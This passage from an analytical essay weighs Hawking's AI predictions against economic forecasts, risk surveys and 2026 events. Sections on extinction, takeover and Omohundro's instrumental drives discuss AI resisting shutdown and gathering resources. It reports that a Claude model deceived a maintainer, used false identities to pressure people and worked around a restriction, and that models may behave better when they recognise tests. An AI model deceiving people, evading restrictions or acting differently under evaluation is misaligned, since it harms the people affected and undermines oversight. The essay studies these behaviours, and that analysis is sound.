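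Recessions could also make the change abrupt. Jaimovich and Siu found in *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* that most of the decline in American routine jobs since the 1980s happened around recessions. Companies may put off replacing people while business is good, then do it all at once in a downturn. If so, steady job figures from a growing economy in 2026 are weak evidence of what would happen in the next recession.

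Neither argument includes a date. The adoption argument fits the years up to 2026 better, but people on both sides would have expected slow effects at first, so the record so far is only weak evidence for it.

### What economists expect

Published estimates of AI's effect on productivity differ by a factor of more than ten. At the low end, Daron Acemoglu (2024) expected about 0.07 percentage points a year. He started from an estimate that AI could affect about 20% of tasks and assumed that it would be profitable to use it for 23% of those within ten years, with average cost savings of about 15%:

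0.20 × 0.23 × 0.15 ≈ 0.007

That is 0.7% over the decade, or 0.07% a year. The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on assumptions about the AI of 2024. If companies used AI for all the exposed tasks and saved 30%, the gain would be 6% over the decade, or about 0.6% a year. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimates that AI could raise annual growth in output per worker by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points in the countries most exposed to it.

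Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues asked economists, AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public to forecast US economic growth. Respondents gave one forecast overall and another assuming that AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. The table shows median forecasts of annual GDP growth.

| Group | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, rapid AI progress | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, rapid AI progress |
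|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Small differences in annual growth compound. After 25 years, an economy that grows by 2.5% a year is 1.9 times as large, one that grows by 3.5% is 2.4 times as large, and one that grows by 5.3% is 3.6 times as large. The economists' rapid scenario is still far below the explosive growth some AI researchers predict. The economists cited past technologies, slow adoption, an ageing population and shortages of infrastructure as reasons to expect slower growth.

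The share of American adults who work or are looking for work is now about 62%. In the rapid scenario, economists expected it to fall to 55% by 2050, with AI causing about half of the decline, or around 10 million jobs. That would be a very large change, but it would happen over 25 years, much more slowly than Amodei described.

On average, the economists gave rapid progress only a 14% chance, and the survey closed before the mathematical results of autumn 2026. Even with a higher probability, forecasters would still disagree. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed mainly about how very capable AI would affect the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. A forecaster could therefore predict every benchmark result correctly and still be badly wrong about jobs.

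The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the same survey, calls the 69 participants "leading economists". Only two came from the category of well-known economists, which included Nobel Prize winners, and as a group the participants were younger and less experienced than the economists invited. Weighting the answers to correct for experience and location made little difference. None of the forecast dates has arrived yet, and economists have no track record of predicting the effects of a technology like AI.

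Economists seem to be taking large effects more seriously. According to a press report quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2026), most still see little evidence that AI is disrupting the job market, but they have started to consider that it "could someday soon".

### Hawking's "great disruption"

Hawking told his Cambridge audience in 2016 that AI would bring "great disruption to our economy". Ten years later, it has changed how programmers work, probably put some call-centre workers out of work, and perhaps made it harder for young people to start certain careers. It has also set off a huge investment boom. But productivity is growing at about its usual rate, and researchers still argue about whether AI has measurably reduced employment. For the economy as a whole, the great disruption does not seem to have happened yet.

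Hawking's newspaper column of December 2016 predicted more specifically that only the most caring, creative or supervisory roles would survive, which already looks partly wrong. Radiologists, many of whom spend their days examining images, are in short supply, while AI has moved quickly into mathematics and programming, which both take a lot of creativity. The looser claim in the speech could still come true. If AI caused the share of adults in the labour force to fall to 55%, almost everyone would agree that he had been right.

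## Predictions that AI will save or destroy humanity

Economists can check Hawking's claim about "great disruption" against figures for employment and output. No such figures exist for his most famous sentence, that powerful AI will be either the best thing that has ever happened to us or the worst. But people can separately examine its claims that AI's effect will be very large and that it won't fall somewhere between very good and very bad.

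Taken literally, Hawking's prediction also requires an extreme outcome. AI would have to be better for humanity than farming, writing or vaccines, or worse than the Black Death or either world war. The prediction would be wrong if AI did only as much good as antibiotics.

### How large an effect do forecasters expect?

In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel how important AI would be by 2040. Panellists used the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their impact on society. Credit cards, for example, are at level 7, the "technology of the decade". The table shows the average probability that panellists gave to each of the three highest levels.

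| Level | Example | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, technology of the century | Electricity | 35% | 34% |
| 9, technology of the millennium | Agriculture | 24% | 23% |
| 10, technology of the epoch | The rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

The experts gave AI a 70% chance of mattering at least as much as electricity, and a 35% chance of mattering at least as much as farming. Hawking's claim probably corresponds to level 9 or 10, an effect at least as large as farming's, since few people would call electricity the biggest thing that ever happened to humanity. If so, the experts considered an effect of that size a serious possibility by 2040, but less likely than not. Hawking gave no date, so his claim could come true later.

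Experts and superforecasters have raised their ratings, while the public's have hardly changed. Among experts who had also answered in summer 2025, the share whose most likely answer was "technology of the century" grew from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters' ratings rose more, from an average expected level of 7.50 to 7.89. All three groups answered before AI's mathematical results of autumn 2026.

The scale measures only size. A plague and its cure could both score 10.

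### Is there really no middle?

Hawking's second claim follows from his first if "large" refers to the overall benefit or harm, because a very large effect must then be very good or very bad. But if "large" refers to how much changes, as on Silver's scale, an enormous change can have mixed results. Farming, for example, made cities and writing possible, but skeletons suggest that many early farmers were shorter and sicker than the foragers before them.

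The best argument against a middle outcome is that people might lose control of AI. People usually make new technologies safer by trial and error, as they did with cars and aeroplanes. That works only while they can still switch the technology off or change it. If machines became far more capable than people, their goals would either suit us or not, and we might be unable to correct a mistake. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Hinton as telling The Guardian in October 2026, "If it takes over, you don't get a second chance." An intelligence explosion of the kind Good described would also leave little time for corrections. On the hopeful side, if machines did research much faster than people, they could solve one problem after another, and the benefits would keep growing.

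This argument assumes that AI becomes far more capable than humans and that one system, or a few with similar goals, ends up in charge. If many systems of similar strength work for people with different aims, they may keep one another in check, as rival companies and countries often do. AI could also be wonderful for some people and terrible for others, or do a lot of good for thirty years and then a lot of harm.

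The panel's detailed forecasts look mixed too. Of the experts, 57.5% expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be somewhat or very positive. About 73% thought it would make people better at solving problems, but 68% thought it would make them worse at forming meaningful relationships. In a later round, which Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes, panellists expected longer lives and faster growth but almost no change in how satisfied people are with their lives. The world average was 5.44 out of 10 in 2025, and no group's median forecast exceeded 6.1, even with rapid AI progress. (Longer lives could still be a great benefit, because an average score doesn't count the extra years.)

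Many AI researchers take both extremes seriously. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, about 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Almost half of that group still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction.

Hawking was asking for research into AI's risks, and for that purpose he didn't need to exclude the middle. Suppose the best outcome is worth +100, the worst −100 and a middling one 0. If the two extremes are equally likely and nothing else can happen, the expected value is zero. Research that moves one percentage point of probability from worst to best raises it to:

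0.51 × 100 − 0.49 × 100 = 2

Now suppose the middling outcome has an 80% chance and each extreme has 10%. Moving one percentage point gives:

0.11 × 100 − 0.09 × 100 = 2

Shifting one percentage point of probability from AI destroying humanity to AI saving it brings the same gain however likely the two outcomes are. Shifting a full point may be harder when these outcomes are less likely, but the case for research requires only a real chance of each.

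### Extinction and takeover

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement gives no probability or timeframe for extinction, so someone who thought the risk was 1% could sign it as easily as someone who thought it was 50%.

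When an interviewer asked Hinton in early 2023 for the chance of AI wiping out humanity, he laughed and said it was somewhere between 0 and 100%, then settled on "not inconceivable" (*Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*). He has since said 10–20%, which he calls a "wild guess". Sources differ on what this figure refers to. Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub* gives it as the chance that AI takes control from people, Constantin as the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades, and Scribner (2026), in *Enough predictions*, as the chance of societal collapse. Anyone judging the forecast would need to know which of these events he meant.

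凤凰网's *AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026) reports that Hinton told the BBC he used to think the danger was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or less. His estimate of the overall chance of disaster has hardly changed, but the shorter period makes his forecast much more alarming. If the chance stays at 10% while the period shrinks from 40 years to ten, the risk per year roughly quadruples, from 0.26% to 1.05%.

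In the same interview, Hinton was responding to Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic. Coxon put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years at more than 10%, and his warning attracted unusual attention, according to *‘Really scary’* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026). He denied that such talk was marketing, and said that many executives and senior researchers sound measured in the press but tell colleagues privately that they are afraid. If he is right, the industry's public statements understate its worries, although people usually suspect that they exaggerate them.

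Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, made the most testable of these warnings. In November 2026 he gave three lectures in Toronto, the first of which *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes at length. He said he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. By takeover he meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and "call the shots", and that people could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die. He put the chance of a takeover at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible.

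Christiano told his listeners that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them. The claim in Wells's subheading that AI "will probably kill most of us" goes further, because the most likely of many causes can still have a probability well below half.

A few days later Christiano said the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers raced ahead without precautions. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, said he was speaking as a private citizen. His two figures are reasonably consistent. A 10% risk each year gives a risk of about 27% over three years (1 − 0.9³). To reach 50% in three years, the yearly risk would need to be about 21%, which is consistent with his statement about racing ahead.

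The expert panel's estimates are much lower. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel in May and June for the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of all people die within five years (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips used to build AI, is at the opposite extreme from Christiano. Dina's *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (2026) reports his view that there is no chance of AI ending the world by 2030.

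| Who | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | AI takeover | Next year | About 10% |
| Christiano | AI takeover, if development races on | Next three years | About 50% |
| Coxon | AI kills everyone | Next ten years | Over 10% |
| Hinton | AI takes control, or wipes out humanity | Coming decades | 10–20% |
| Median expert, if AI progress is slow | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people | By 2030 | 0.08% |
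| Same | Same | By 2100 | 2% |
| Median expert, if AI progress is rapid | Same | By 2030 | 1% |
| Same | Same | By 2100 | 10% |
| Huang | AI ends the world | By 2030 | 0% |

Some of the disagreement is about definitions, because a takeover needn't kill anyone and a catastrophe needn't involve a takeover. But that can't explain all of it. Even assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert's figure for the whole period to 2030 is a tenth of Christiano's figure for a single year. The panel's estimate for the years to 2030 is closer to Huang's view than to Christiano's, but its estimate for the period to 2100, assuming rapid progress, reaches the bottom of Hinton's range. In that scenario, the median expert attributes about two-thirds of the total risk of a global catastrophe to AI.

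The panel has usually underestimated AI's abilities, but that doesn't necessarily mean its estimates of the risk of catastrophe are too low, because forecasters' accuracy on short-run questions has shown no link with their views on catastrophe.

### Cures, long lives and the people in between

Dario Amodei made the best-known recent prediction of great benefits in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He argued that once AI is more capable than a Nobel prize winner in most fields, it could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. He thought this might bring treatments for nearly all infectious diseases, the elimination of most cancer and a doubling of the human lifespan. The prediction is conditional on such AI existing, and the five to ten years begin only then.

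Amodei is at least as well known for his warnings. Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, calls him "Doomer Dario" and mentions his fears about biological weapons and human extinction. Like Hawking, Amodei predicts both extremes without contradicting himself, because each depends on how people handle the technology.

The panel's median expert expects much less from medicine than Amodei does. With rapid AI progress, US life expectancy would rise from 79 years to 95 by 2100, or to 85 with slow progress. The experts expected annual deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to fall from about 2.5 million in 2023 to 500,000 in 2050 with rapid progress, or to 1.65 million with slow progress. Many panellists doubted that new treatments would soon make the main difference, because these deaths result largely from poverty and weak health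 systems. Amodei's essay also discusses such obstacles, but he expects AI to overcome them faster.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, who expect people and institutions to determine how quickly AI affects society, reject both extremes. They think the most neglected defence is to make society more resilient. If they are right, Hawking may have been correct about the size of the effect but wrong to rule out outcomes between the extremes. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* also reports that most of its panel's forecasts fall "far short" of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

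Years without a catastrophe or a miracle seem to confirm the middle position, but they are weak evidence for it because Hinton and Amodei would also have expected most of those years to pass without either.

### Were the earlier alarms false?

Huang thinks the warnings have proved wrong. In September 2026, he said of Hinton, "All of his predictions have been wrong. Enough predictions." He has also said of people who predict AI doom that "their track record is horrible".

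According to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, Hinton concedes that he was wrong about radiologists and now thinks he was too early by about a factor of three. That would move his five-year deadline to about 2031. But he also predicted in 2023 that rogue AI would learn to manipulate people to avoid being switched off (Hogg, 2023, *Rogue AI will learn to 'manipulate people'*), and events in 2026 have confirmed part of that prediction.

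Huang's underlying argument is that the latest warning that machines will destroy us is probably false, because people have often given such warnings and none has come true. This reasoning is sensible in most fields, but it works badly here for several reasons.

Most of the old warnings had no deadline. Hawking said AI "could" end the human race, and the passage of time has not made that false. Many warnings also depended on machines that nobody had built. Good's remarks about an ultraintelligent machine applied only if one existed, so they could not be tested in 1985. Counting such warnings as misses mistakes conditional predictions for predictions about when something would happen.

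The record of extinction forecasts is also distorted, because nobody would be left to record a correct one. Suppose the risk had been 10% in each of the past five decades. The chance of surviving all five would be 0.9⁵, or about 59%, and the survivors would see five false alarms out of five, just as they would if the risk had been zero. A takeover as Christiano defines it is different, because people might survive it and could record that he was right.

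Warnings can also prevent what they warn about. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases in spray cans and refrigerators would destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut production of the gases, and the worst of the predicted damage never happened. People don't generally consider the warning a false alarm, because scientists had measured the damage as it began and could see its cause. Precautions against AI's risks are only starting. The panel gives a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

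All of these defences work just as well for a baseless warning. Someone who says that an undiscovered force could destroy the Earth has never been proved wrong either, and can put each year the Earth survives down to luck or good precautions. People who warn about AI can fairly reject Huang's argument, but if their record can't count against them, they can't cite it as evidence either and have to rely on their reasons.

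False alarms can also do harm. Huang says that talk of doom may frighten young people away from college. Hinton compares the risk to a 10% chance that a bus will crash, and says nobody would board such a bus. His comparison supports caution more clearly than it supports stopping AI, because waiting for the next bus takes a few minutes, while going without AI could mean losing the lives that Amodei hopes it will save.

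Christiano gave up most of the protection by naming dates. Suppose somebody considers it equally likely that the risk is 10% a year, as he says, and that it is zero. After one year without a takeover, the probability that Christiano is right becomes:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.47

One year without an AI takeover would barely change confidence in the forecast. If three years of racing ahead carried even odds of a takeover and none happened, confidence would fall substantially, to about 33%. That is a much fairer test than is possible for Hawking's claim about what AI "could" do. Huang's 0% forecast would look perfect nine times out of ten even if the real risk were 10%.

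### Omohundro's chess computer

The ozone case suggests looking for early signs of the mechanism instead of waiting for the disaster. In 2008, Steve Omohundro made the most useful prediction of this kind about AI, and Hawking borrowed his argument.

Omohundro imagined a very intelligent computer whose only goal is to play good chess. It has no wish to harm anyone, but it will win more games if it improves itself or gets more computing power, and it will win none if somebody switches it off or changes its goal. So it has reasons to protect itself, keep its goal and gather resources, although nobody programmed it to do so. The same reasoning applies to almost any other goal. Hinton similarly warns that an AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people", as quoted by Ma (2026) in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*.

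Armstrong and colleagues split Omohundro's argument into a weak claim, that AI systems could develop such drives, and a strong claim, that they very probably would. In 2014 they considered the weak claim nearly certain, since every step makes the machine better at its task. The strong claim needs more assumptions. Omohundro expected machines to become consistent maximisers, partly because inconsistent preferences can be exploited. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea will pay a penny for each swap, and after three swaps will have the original drink and three pennies less. But people have inconsistent preferences and seldom lose much to such tricks. Many people also turn down power and money. If machines resemble people in these respects, the drives might be weak or absent.

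In 2026 researchers saw some of this behaviour in practice. The UK AI Security Institute reported that during a test with live internet access, one of Anthropic's Claude models had acted against a real software project and deceived its maintainer. Discussing the case in Toronto, Christiano said the system "ran into humans as an obstacle" and used false identities to pressure them, according to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026). The institute said no harm resulted. Anthropic separately reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, mostly by working around a restriction when it should have stopped. The company called the impact minimal.

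These incidents support the weak claim, which previously rested on argument alone. A system with an ordinary task treated people and rules as obstacles, much as Omohundro expected. The incidents only partly match Hinton's 2023 prediction, because the model manipulated people to finish its task, not to avoid being switched off. Nothing in the reports suggests that the model made a lasting effort to protect itself or gather power.

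The incidents provide less evidence about the strong claim. The institute had turned off some of the usual safeguards for its test. When it repeated the scenario, newer models misbehaved less often, but their outputs also identified the scenario as a test more often, so some may have behaved better for that reason. The cause may also differ from the one Omohundro proposed. Hinton and Christiano think that training rewards systems for high scores, and that systems learn to get those scores by whatever means work. If so, developers may be able to fix the problem by changing what they reward, but the behaviour will be much harder to remove if it follows from having almost any goal.

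Such incidents are only modest evidence of a coming takeover, because early systems would probably misbehave in a safe world too, and developers would catch and correct them. If someone puts the chance of a takeover at 5% and thinks these incidents are 1.5 times as likely in a world heading for one as in a world that isn't, the odds rise from 5:95 to 7.5:95, or about 7.3%. Someone who had dismissed the idea as science fiction should raise their estimate by more. Better counts of the incidents would help with these estimates. In October 2026 Hinton and about 400 other scientists called for an international body that would set standards for containing AI models that can hack, and would record every failure.

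### Weapons and the power of the few

Hawking's warning about autonomous weapons is easier to check because he signed a 2015 open letter predicting that they would be feasible within years. That prediction was correct. A United Nations panel of experts reported in 2021 that drones used in Libya the year before could attack targets without a link to an operator, though it did not establish that any had killed someone that way. Since then, both sides in the war in Ukraine have used drones that can steer themselves on the final approach to a target.

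This success barely affects the larger claim, because a commander still decides to launch such a drone, and its harm so far resembles that of other weapons. It does show that people who warn about AI can correctly predict what will happen and by when, and that warning about a development doesn't always prevent it.

The expert panel expects serious accidents and attacks long before anything on Hawking's scale. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The panel thought that such an event, if it happens, is as likely as not to come by 2035, which puts the overall chance by then at about 31%. The experts most often expected it to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. An event of that size would be dreadful but far from the worst ever, since the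 Black Death killed tens of millions of people.

Hawking's other warning, about "new ways for the few to oppress the many", is more directly relevant to the claim. If AI gave a small group lasting control over everyone else, that could be among the worst things ever to happen, even if no machine had goals of its own. The OECD's *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* lists concentration of power among its ten priority risks.

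Forecasters can track part of this with the Democracy Index, the Economist Intelligence Unit's regular rating of countries' political systems. It currently classes two of the ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. The median expert expects that number to stay about the same to 2040, but sees a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the other eight will join them if AI progresses rapidly. A rise would be hard to attribute to AI, since democracies also fail for other reasons. To support Hawking's warning, researchers would have to show that governments had used AI for surveillance or censorship, and that people could no longer vote them out.

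### Results in science and medicine

The hopeful prediction has stronger evidence in science than in medicine. AI now solves famous mathematical problems, and AI developers have won a Nobel prize for predicting the shapes of proteins, which helps biologists understand diseases and design drugs. In medicine, a large Swedish trial found that fewer breast cancers were diagnosed between screenings when AI supported the screening. That is a benefit, but AI has not yet done anything comparable to vaccination, which ended smallpox after the disease had killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century.

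The panel's forecasts for tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria offer a way to check progress before 2050. Annual deaths would have to fall by about 5.8% a year to go from 2.5 million in 2023 to 500,000 in 2050, but by only 1.5% a year to reach 1.65 million. By 2033, the faster decline would bring annual deaths to about 1.4 million and the slower one to about 2.1 million, a difference that would be easy to see in health statistics. The decline might not be steady, though, and the largest gains could come late.

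AI's results in mathematics and science support Hawking's claim about the size of AI's effects much more than they support the hopeful half of his sentence. A system that can design a medicine may also help someone design a poison, and one that can speed up research on disease can also speed up research on AI itself.
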